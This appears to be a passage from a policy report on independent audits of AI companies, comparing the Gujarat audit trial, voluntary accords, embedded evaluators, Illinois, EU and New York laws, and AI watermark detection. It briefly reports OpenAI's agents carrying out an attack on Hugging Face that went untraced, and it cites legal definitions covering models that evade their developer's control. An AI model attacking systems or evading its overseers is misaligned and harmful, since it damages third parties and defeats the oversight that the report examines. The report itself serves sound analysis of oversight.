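The system already had rules meant to keep auditors honest. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. But the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost around 40,000 rupees. Some auditors were therefore probably skipping measurements.

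The trial covered 473 plants. Duflo and colleagues randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee, initially 45,000 rupees, from a central pool.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to re-check a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
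- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the trial, the engineers also made unannounced visits to a sample of these plants, so the researchers could compare how truthful the auditors were under each system.

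Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, presumably because passing easily would have looked suspicious. The new system reduced false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between readings. Most of that drop came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

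Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and Duflo and colleagues found that these firms reported more truthfully under the new one. The new incentives therefore didn't work just by replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

The trial can't show how much each part contributed, because the researchers introduced them as a package. The higher fee alone is unlikely to explain the result. Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work properly added about 26,000 rupees to an auditor's costs, while the average payment rose by only 21,000, so an auditor could have made more money by taking the higher fee and inventing the readings. The re-checks probably discouraged this, and the researchers found some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy payments helped too.

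### Would the same changes work for AI?

Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors. The basic incentive is the same in AI, but the improvement would probably not be the same size. Gujarat's audits were so unreliable that they had a lot of room to improve, and there is no comparable measurement of how often AI auditors mislead their readers.

AI audits are also harder to re-check than pollution audits. A second laboratory can measure the sulphur dioxide from the same chimney a few days later, and a second AI auditor can rerun a random sample of tests if the company keeps a copy of the model and its settings. But two honest auditors may disagree about whether a company takes safety seriously enough. If the first auditor's pay depended on agreement with the second, the first might write what they expected the second to say.

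Gujarat's regulations fixed the report's format and the pollutants to measure, so a plant could not ask its auditor to leave out the worst ones. Because an AI company can often limit what its auditor examines, paying auditors from a pool would do little about narrow audits unless someone other than the company also set the scope.

Gujarat's regulator could also fine a plant, close it or have its electricity cut off. Duflo and colleagues think plants reduced pollution because they expected the regulator to receive more reliable reports. More honest AI audits might not change what companies do if nobody with the power to act reads them.

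### The White House accord

The most prominent plan for AI audits in the United States leaves the choice of auditor to the companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight. Each company should have:

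- internal controls that monitor its models during training and use
- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work
- an independent committee of its board that receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems

The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the accord but called it only "a start".

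The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House announced dates it had agreed with the companies. The companies are to hire their external auditors by 31 December 2026, and they committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same date, according to the White House, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

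The auditors may therefore start before there are standards to audit against. Each company will also write its own standards and might ask its new auditor to help. The auditor would then be judging controls it had helped design.

*Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) criticises the accord for not defining who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could both keep their promise even if one's audit was far more rigorous than the other's. Desai wants auditors to disclose their commercial relationships before they begin, use defined criteria and submit to independent reviews of their work. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules about who can do them. The criticism is still sound, because a promise to hire an "independent" auditor guarantees little if the company can define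 "independent" itself.

### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei had proposed closer oversight two weeks before the accord. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called on every frontier AI company to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this immediately and compared the evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

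The evaluators would have the right to publish their findings. Anthropic could redact information that was security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, but it could not redact a finding simply because it was unfavourable.

Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, and Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, raised two objections when they spoke to Krywko. The first is that auditors who work alongside the company's staff may come to see them as friends. Edwards called this arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo described auditors who get a desk and a badge, enjoy Friday drinks with the staff and then find it hard to criticise them.

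This problem is hard to solve because auditors also need that contact. Chiodo himself says that they mainly need access to people, and that a million documents can be as useless as none. Regularly replacing team members would limit friendships, but each new member would have to learn how the company works.

The second objection is to redaction. Chiodo thinks a company that reserves the right to hold things back has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards expects redaction decisions to be political and commercial. Amodei's rule against removing unfavourable findings partly answers them, but a finding can be both unfavourable and proprietary. If an evaluator discovered that a secret training method made a model harder to monitor, the company could remove the finding to protect the method, and the public would not learn about the danger.

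Anthropic put the plan into practice in October. It brought six METR employees into its offices and gave them company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). It is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

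METR's November reviews were an early test of the redaction rule. Anthropic redacted them heavily, but METR still disagreed publicly with the company about its early warning threshold. This is some evidence that embedded evaluators can criticise their hosts. But METR agreed that the risk was low, so the case doesn't show what would happen if a finding threatened a major release.

An evaluator can also depend on a company without taking its money. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR acknowledges, in a disclosure SE Gyges quotes, that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. The comparison with banks is weak because Anthropic could end METR's access, whereas a bank can't remove its supervisors.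 For an organisation whose work depends on access, this threat could have much the same effect as losing a contract.

By November, Amodei was calling for legal requirements, and included auditing and embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). A law could stop companies from ending an evaluator's access after a bad report, which a voluntary commitment can't do.

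### Comparing the remedies

The Gujarat trial and the proposals for AI suggest several ways to make auditors more independent.

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Paying auditors from a shared pool | The auditee can use the fee as a reward or a threat | The auditee may still choose the auditor |
| Assigning auditors at random | The auditee can shop for a lenient auditor | The auditee may still limit the scope or access |
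| Cooling-off periods between jobs | Auditors may hope to work for the auditee, or may have just left it | The audit firm still wants the next contract |
| Accreditation | The auditee can hire someone unqualified | Accredited firms still compete to please clients |
| An "auditor of auditors" | Nobody punishes careless or false reports | This body also needs independence and skilled staff |
| Legal protection for good-faith researchers | Outsiders may fear being sued for testing a product | They see little of the company's internal work |

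The first two remedies have the best evidence, but only in combination with re-checks. Duflo and colleagues argue that the measures reinforce each other. If plants can choose their auditors, auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency even when someone re-checks their readings. Without re-checks, a plant could secretly pay its assigned auditor.

Anthropic published a policy framework in mid-2026 that, according to The Decoder, would require large developers to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them and proposes a system for rating and assigning evaluators to prevent "evaluator shopping". But a fee from the developer is itself a financial tie, so the rule would work best if the fee came from a shared pool.

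Deciding who runs the audit pool and chooses the auditors would probably be harder than funding it. If a moderately deep audit costs about $1 million, the lower end of Brundage and colleagues' rough estimate, a $6 million pool would pay for one audit for each of the accord's six signatories. But the accord doesn't give anyone the authority to run the pool or choose the auditors, and the Gujarat trial offers little guidance because the researchers themselves assigned the auditors and used money raised for the study.

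Auditors can also avoid taking fees from auditees by relying on donations. METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in funding commitments in six months. But donors can have their own interests, so an evaluator that relies on them should disclose who they are and whether they have a stake in an AI company.

Public funding doesn't guarantee independence either. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had asked officials at the US government's AI testing centre, an independent division of the Commerce Department, to report informally to one of its offices. A government that wants its country's AI companies to succeed may pressure its own evaluators.

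The Gujarat trial makes accreditation and limits on how long an auditor can keep a client look less effective. Both rules were already in place there, and 29% of audits were still false. The regulator could have struck off dishonest auditors, but its reviews of their reports were mostly a formality. Such rules may work better if enforced.

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" for this purpose. It would be a nonprofit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have final approval of its standards. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which a 2002 US law created after a series of accounting scandals. That board decides who may audit public companies, and it investigates and fines auditors. But companies still choose and pay their auditors, so the conflict of interest remains. The Gujarat results suggest that a similar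 body for AI audits should re-check a random sample of them rather than wait for complaints.

The shortage of qualified auditors makes all of these remedies harder to apply. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial. The few hundred people at specialist AI evaluation bodies could staff few audits if every audit team had to match the development team role for role, as Chiodo advises. Random assignment could still stop companies from shopping around for an auditor if there were only three or four suitable firms. But those firms would repeatedly audit the same few companies, and might be lenient with one to stay on good terms with it.

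Strict independence rules could worsen the shortage of qualified auditors. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who move in either direction between AI companies and auditors. This would exclude some of the people who best understand how frontier models work. Brundage and colleagues also suggest accrediting auditors for particular specialties and letting several organisations share an audit. A cybersecurity firm could then examine how a company protects its models while another group tests what the models can do.

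Legal protection for researchers could let more people look for problems without any new audit contracts. Someone who tests a chatbot without permission may break the company's terms of use and risk being sued or losing their account. Brundage and colleagues recommend protecting good-faith researchers and auditors who follow established best practices. These researchers would have no fee or contract to lose, so they could publish findings that a paid auditor might soften. But most would have only an ordinary user's access, so they could not check what a company does with its unreleased models.

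## What legally required audits certify

A law can force a company to hire an auditor and open its records, which good-faith researchers and voluntary accords can't do. But the law also determines which question the auditor answers, often one much narrower than whether a system is safe. In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require third-party audits of AI developers. The requirement starts in 2028, so nobody has carried out such an audit yet, but the law's wording already shows how much a clean report would mean.

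### Who and what the Illinois law covers

The audit requirement in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, including any later fine-tuning, and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A company can't easily dispute whether it meets these thresholds. But a start-up with an extremely capable model and $400 million in revenue would not need an audit, and neither would a rich company that trained such a model with less computing power than the threshold.

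The Act is mainly about catastrophic risk. It defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or acted in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
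- evaded the control of its developer or user

The definition therefore excludes a hiring tool that unfairly rejects women. It also excludes a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice to thousands of people one at a time, because no single incident harms more than 50 people.

### Auditing a framework the company wrote

From 1 January 2028, every large frontier developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document describing how it manages catastrophic risk. The Act requires the framework to cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which the company considers a model's abilities dangerous, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using models inside the company. But the company chooses the thresholds, tests and safeguards itself.

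The audit requirement starts on the same day, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Each year, the company must hire a third party to audit its compliance with the section of the Act that requires the framework. Most of the auditor's work will probably be checking that the framework covers the ten topics and that the company follows it.

Suppose one developer promises that outside experts will test every model for weapons-related abilities before release, but skips this step once. Another promises only to "consider appropriate testing" and does very little testing. The auditor would have to report that the first developer departed from its framework, but might find that the second complied. This gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks. The Act does make it harder to weaken a framework quietly, because a company that makes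 a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The same section of the Act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor could report a breach if a company called a model low-risk when its own tests suggested otherwise. This may be the strongest part of the audit because it goes beyond the company's own promises. But the ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so the auditor would have to judge the quality of the company's reasoning, as METR did in its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. A cautious auditor might prefer to assess only whether the company followed its framework.

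The bill limits the audit to "this Section", although Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as covering the whole Act. Other sections protect whistleblowers and require companies to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. An auditor would see how a company plans to identify and respond to incidents, one of the framework's ten topics, but would not have to check that the company reported each incident on time.

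The attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI was slow to trace to its own agents, illustrates how the findings of this kind of audit depend on what the company promised. An auditor could have found a violation if OpenAI had promised in its framework to monitor agents continuously during tests. But if OpenAI had promised only a monthly review, it could have complied and still missed the attack.

### How the auditor reaches a conclusion

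The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section, and must describe and explain any material deviations. The Act does not define "substantially" or "material", so two auditors could disagree about whether one skipped test matters. It also doesn't specify a level of assurance. Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but these are much better established for company accounts than for AI safety.

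The report must also contain a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether it has given senior staff the responsibility and power to carry out the framework. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that the Act doesn't otherwise define "internal controls". Latham & Watkins suggest they could include a chief AI safety officer, board oversight and procedures for reporting serious incidents to senior managers. A good assessment of these controls could expose weaknesses that a vague framework would hide. But it wouldn't show that a model is safe, because a company that is well organised to catch problems can still build a dangerous one.

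Auditors must receive all materials "reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of everything the company has published under the Act. The company may make them read these materials on its premises, and may restrict copying and note-taking. The Act doesn't mention letting auditors test the models, so an auditor who wanted to run tests would have to argue that it could not check compliance without them.

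The Act bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and can rehire the same one every year, so the auditor still has a financial incentive to be lenient.

It may also be hard to find an auditor. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026), a newspaper column, argues that the Act "describes a profession that does not exist". The auditor needs experience of employing or contracting with specialists in frontier AI safety. Latham & Watkins expect few candidates in the short term, because financial auditors may lack this expertise and AI safety researchers may have no formal auditing experience.

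### Who sees the findings

The auditor gives its report to the developer. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's attorney general and emergency management agency. The developer may remove whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. The developer decides which removals are necessary, but must describe and justify each one as far as it can without revealing the protected information.

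The state therefore receives the same edited report as the public. DLA Piper points out that the Act gives no state body an explicit right to see the full version. Officials can request access to the report, but under the Act the developer's redactions apply to that access too. Another clause exempts any unredacted copies the state holds from freedom of information requests, so legislators seem to have expected that officials might sometimes obtain one. The developer must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards, so the attorney general might be able to get it through a lawsuit.

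The attorney general enforces the Act, and a developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, including for breaking its own framework. But if the auditor finds such a breach, the attorney general may have to learn about it from a report that the developer has edited.

### Self-assessment in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to complete a conformity assessment before putting the system on the market. A provider is a company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The assessment is a procedure to establish that the system meets the Act's requirements, and the Act requires most providers to carry it out themselves.

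The EU AI Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas. According to the original text of the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers in seven of them, including employment, assess themselves through "internal control". Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the procedure, which requires the provider to verify its own quality management system and examine its own technical documentation. A vendor's declaration that its hiring tool conforms to the Act is therefore the vendor's own opinion, although the authorities can investigate it later.

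The eighth area is biometrics, which includes some systems that identify people from their physical features. A biometrics provider can choose self-assessment only if it has fully applied the EU's official technical standards or an approved substitute. Otherwise it must use a notified body, an independent organisation that a national government has authorised to do assessments. If police or immigration authorities will use the system, a public regulator does the assessment instead of a notified body. AI systems in products already covered by other EU safety laws follow the procedures in those laws, some of which also involve notified bodies.

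The Commission may extend outside assessment to the other seven areas, but it must consider how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough notified bodies. A provider must repeat the assessment after substantially modifying a system. This addresses configuration drift, but for most listed uses the provider would again be assessing itself.

None of these high-risk duties has started. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect in July and also amended Article 43, says that technical standards and national arrangements for conformity assessment were running late. A separate online guide, also called *Digital Omnibus on AI*, explains that the amendment delayed the duties for the listed uses by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products by 12 months, to 2 August 2028.

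The EU takes a different approach to general-purpose models, which the Commission can evaluate itself. Article 92 of the AI Act allows it to appoint independent experts and to request access to a model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (The Next Web, August 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to restrict these models' access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

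Unlike an Illinois auditor, the Commission takes no fee from the company, can decide which model to examine and can act on what it finds. But the Act allows these evaluations without requiring them at regular intervals, so a model can be on the European market without the Commission having tested it.

### The impact ratio in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 is the oldest law in force that requires audits of commercial AI systems. Since July 2023, employers there have needed an independent bias audit every year for any automated tool that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. They must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use the tool.

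The main result of the audit is the impact ratio. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines it as

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants who move forward in the hiring process. These figures come from an example in the rule:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
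|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 797 | 412 | 51.7% | 1.00 |
| Black or African American | 390 | 170 | 43.6% | 0.84 |

The selection rate is 43.6% for Black applicants (170 of 390) and 51.7% for white applicants (412 of 797). Dividing the first rate by the second gives an impact ratio of 0.84. This is above 0.8, the "four-fifths" level below which US officials often suspect discrimination. If a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

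Auditors calculate these ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity and by the two combined. They do not have to check whether the tool discriminates by age or disability, or whether it picks good employees.

Local Law 144 also sets no pass mark. The department's rule gives the example of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". Only 25% of Asian women score above the median, compared with 75% of the highest-scoring groups, so their impact ratio is 0.33. An employer could publish this figure and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, although it might be breaking other laws against discrimination. Compliance shows that an auditor calculated the ratios and the employer published them, whatever they were.

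Even an accurate ratio may reveal little about a particular employer. Several employers that use the same tool can share an audit based on their combined data. If the tool works badly for one small employer's applicants, the larger employers' data could hide this.

The ratios are also unstable for small groups. In the rule's first example, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would raise it to 0.90. The rule therefore lets auditors leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This makes statistical sense, but people in the smallest groups may learn nothing about how the tool treats their group.

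### Why so few employers published audits

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tried to find out how many employers complied by having 155 students search for audits as if they were applying for jobs. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers in October and November 2023. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling candidates about the tools. Only 11 employers had published both.

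These figures don't prove that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have used them in ways the law doesn't cover. The students could also have missed documents that were hard to find, or notices that employers sent only to applicants. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell how many were required to. The sample also came mainly from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so it may not represent other kinds of work.

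The law gives employers wide discretion over whether they need an audit. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same tool, and only one would need an audit. If the other said its recruiters gave more weight to interviews, an applicant could not check this. Of the 26 employers that answered questions from Wright and colleagues, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another employer said it used such tools elsewhere but avoided them for jobs in New York City.

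The published results were also suspiciously good, with only 9 of the 386 impact ratios below 0.8. In a companion study, auditors told researchers that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below this level. Some also said that clients had paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it. This evidence is second-hand, but it is consistent with employers' incentives. The maximum fine is $1,500 a day for each violation, or about $550,000 a year, while a published ratio below 0.8 could help someone win a much more expensive discrimination case. An employer might therefore decide that publishing a bad result is riskier than breaking the law by withholding it.

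### What happened when the state checked the city

New York's State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. In the review, published in December 2025, the Comptroller called that enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

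The city relied on complaints to find violations, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to its 311 hotline never reached the right department. The department had also reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The difference suggests that the city missed mistakes even in audits it had reviewed, although the potential problems were not confirmed violations.

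*New Yorkers Deserve a Transparent Hiring Process* (2025), a newsletter from the Comptroller reposted by 100 Percent Bronx, says the city had particular trouble finding violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI. Applicants often did not know about the tools, so they had no reason to complain, and better call handling will not change that. The city has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It plans to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate, which could help establish who needs an audit. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) separately orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

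Illinois avoids the worst of these problems. Few companies train models with 10²⁶ calculations and have revenue above $500 million, so the attorney general should notice if one of them publishes no audit. The fines are also much larger. But an Illinois developer still has discretion over what it promises in its framework and what it redacts, so a published audit could be as uninformative as many of New York's.

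### Licensing the auditors

Latham & Watkins found no equivalent of the Illinois audit in California's frontier AI law, which only requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors. A California bill introduced in 2025, AB 1405, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and would give the public a way to report misconduct. Enrolment would make auditors easier to identify and investigate, but it would not by itself show that they were competent.

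The Illinois Act does not require auditors to have a licence. Virginia is considering stronger oversight. Its SB 384, which became law in 2026, directs officials to study whether the state should have a system of "independent verification organizations". A discussion draft of the federal Great American AI Act would have the government license and oversee such bodies and require large frontier developers to hire them for audits, DLA Piper reports.

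As introduced in 2025, another California bill, SB 813, would let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI systems, and would give certified developers some protection in lawsuits over injuries and property damage. This protection could persuade companies to seek certification voluntarily. But it would also make a weak standard more harmful, because someone harmed by a certified system could find it harder to win compensation.

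## What a watermark in AI-generated content proves

A legally required audit examines a company or a system, so it doesn't show whether an AI system wrote a particular post or made a particular image. A watermark can help answer that question, but how much a detection result proves depends on the detector's error rates and on how much AI-generated content is watermarked.

### How a text watermark works

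A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and then picks one partly at random. Several tokens would often do equally well, and Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, used this freedom to hide a signal. Before each new token, their program takes these steps:

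1. It combines the previous token with a secret key to produce a random-looking number.
2. It uses that number to split the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list.
3. It raises the score of every green token by a fixed amount.
4. The model picks a token as usual, but now with a tilt towards green.

The lists change at every step, so no word is always green and a reader notices nothing odd. Someone with the key can recreate each pair of lists and count the green tokens without the model. A human writer has no reason to favour green tokens, so if each list holds half the vocabulary, about half of the writer's tokens will be green by chance.

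The detector converts the count into a z-score, which measures how far the count is above the average for unmarked text:

z = (s − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of tokens in the passage, s is the number of green ones, and γ is the green list's share of the vocabulary. Take a passage of 200 tokens, of which 130 are green, with γ = 0.5. Unmarked text would have 100 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1, so

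z = (130 − 100) / 7.1 ≈ 4.2

Only about 1 in 100,000 unmarked passages would score this high. Kirchenbauer and colleagues set their detection threshold at a score of 4, which gives a false positive rate of about 3 in 100,000. At that threshold, their detector caught 98.4% of watermarked 200-token passages in a test on a small language model.

For a given share of green tokens, the z-score doubles each time the passage becomes four times as long. If 65% of the tokens are green, as in the example, a passage of 50 tokens has a z-score of only 2.1, which nearly 2% of unmarked passages would reach. A passage of 800 tokens has a score of 8.5.

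Predictable text carries only a weak watermark because the model has few likely tokens to choose from. The main setting in the paper multiplies the odds of a green token by about 7.4. If a green and a red token start out equally likely, the model will pick the green one 88% of the time. But "Obama" almost always follows "Barack", so if "Obama" is red and starts with a probability of 99.9%, the model will still pick it more than 99% of the time. Most of the passages the detector missed were predictable in this way, and often the model was reproducing memorised human-written text.

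The false positive rate also holds only if the tokens are roughly independent. If a person writes the same phrase 30 times, its pattern of green and red tokens repeats too, and the text could get a high score by accident. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore suggest counting each repeated phrase only once.

### SynthID for text

The green-list scheme makes some words slightly more common than they would otherwise be. SynthID-Text, which Google has used in its Gemini chatbot since 2024, avoids this in its usual configuration by keeping the model's probabilities and changing only the source of the randomness.

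*Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) describes the method as a tournament. The model draws several candidates for the next token according to its own probabilities, so a likely token may appear more than once. In each round, the key and the preceding tokens give each candidate a score of 0 or 1. Candidates are compared in pairs and the one with the higher score advances, with ties settled at random. To check a text, the detector recalculates the scores of its tokens and averages them. Unmarked text averages about 0.5 and marked text somewhat more.

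When two different candidates are compared, the winner scores 1 three-quarters of the time, because it scores 0 only if both candidates score 0. When only one next token is possible, all the candidates are the same and the tournament has no effect. SynthID therefore has the same weakness on predictable text as the green list.

Anthropic adopted a version of SynthID-Text for Claude in August 2026. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) compares the watermark to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The moves look just as random to the players, but someone who knows pi could later recognise the game.

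Google's largest published trial compared about 20 million Gemini responses with and without the watermark, using users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024). The ratings showed no statistically significant difference. This is good evidence that users didn't notice a drop in quality, although Google ran the trial itself and published only aggregate results. The ratings don't measure how often the detector finds the watermark.

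Nemecek and colleagues used Google's public code on two open-weight models to measure how a watermark affects text quality and how often it is detected. They generated answers to 500 open-ended questions with and without the watermark. On prose, the watermark changed quality no more than rerunning the model with a different random seed did. With the false positive rate set at 1%, the detector caught 39% of watermarked 200-token passages and between 56% and 59% of 400-token passages.

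On computer code, detection was barely better than chance. The watermark often left no mark to find, and between 25% and 31% of the code samples were identical, character for character, with and without it. This is a bigger problem than damage to the code, which users had complained Anthropic's watermark would cause. Nemecek and colleagues found a loss of about three percentage points in correctness on one model and no measurable loss on the other.

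These detection rates are much lower than the 98.4% for the green list, even though they were measured at a looser threshold. The green-list test used a setting that visibly favours some tokens, which strengthens the signal, but the tests also used different models and texts. Google's own detector may also do better than the simple average of scores that Nemecek and colleagues used. The results don't establish how well the watermarks in Gemini or Claude work, because neither Google nor Anthropic has disclosed its settings.

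### SynthID for images

For images, SynthID uses two neural networks. One makes tiny changes to the pixels of a finished image, so it can mark the output of any generator. The other learns to recognise those changes even after someone edits the image. Images have far more room for a signal than text does. A 512 by 512 image has more than 260,000 pixels to adjust, while a 200-token passage has at most 200 token choices, many with only one likely option.

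The detector gives each image a score, and Google has to decide how high a score must be to count as a hit. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) recommends comparing the score with those of a large set of images known to be unmarked. If only one in 1,000 of those images scores as high, a threshold set at that score has a false positive rate of about 0.1%, as long as the images people check resemble the ones in the set. The detector can also return no verdict when a score is ambiguous.

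Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O, a version of SynthID that Google offers to partners, on 10,000 images. They applied 30 everyday changes, including compression, rotation, filters and added text. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the detector found 99.98% of the marks when the strength of the changes varied, and 99.72% when every change was at its strongest. The next-best method found 83.37% in the harder test. In a separate study, human raters found fewer visible flaws in images marked by SynthID-O than in those marked by any of the competing methods.

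The results are impressive, but Google's own researchers produced them, and the test covered ordinary edits rather than determined attacks. Gowal and colleagues say that perfect security is impossible and that they aimed to make attacks difficult and expensive.

Google says more than 180 billion pieces of content carried a SynthID watermark by October 2026 (gen-ai.news, *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks*, 2026). On 6 October, Google opened a website where anyone who signs in can check an image, video or audio file. The site recognises only marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao (Rijo, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, 2026). Support for Apple is coming, according to Simons (*Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, 2026).

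### What a hit or a miss is worth

In a hypothetical set of a million social media posts, half are AI-generated, and a fifth of those carry a watermark. A detector catches 90% of the marked posts and wrongly flags 1% of the unmarked ones.

| Posts | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-made, marked | 90,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| AI-made, unmarked | 4,000 | 396,000 | 400,000 |
| Human-made | 5,000 | 495,000 | 500,000 |
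| All | 99,000 | 901,000 | 1,000,000 |

A randomly chosen post has a 50% chance of being AI-made. Of the 99,000 flagged posts, 94,000 are AI-made, so a flag raises that chance to about 95%. But 406,000 of the 901,000 unflagged posts are AI-made too, so the absence of a flag lowers the chance only from 50% to about 45%.

Failing to find a watermark is informative only when nearly all AI systems mark their output. A better detector would hardly help, because most AI-made posts have no mark to find. Even if it caught every marked post, 44% of the unflagged posts would still be AI-made. If instead every AI-made post carried a mark and the detector still caught 90% of them, that share would fall to about 9%.

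A hit is strong evidence only if false positives are rare compared with true positives. Even in the original example, the detector wrongly flags 5,000 posts by people. If just 1% of the million posts were AI-made and nothing else changed, about 84% of the flagged posts would be human-made. If the false positive rate were also 3 in 100,000, as in the green-list paper, about 98% of the flagged posts would be AI-made. A teacher who checks thousands of honest students' essays should therefore want a false positive rate far below 1%.

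The assumed detection rate of 90% is generous for written posts on social media, because many are too short to carry a clear signal.

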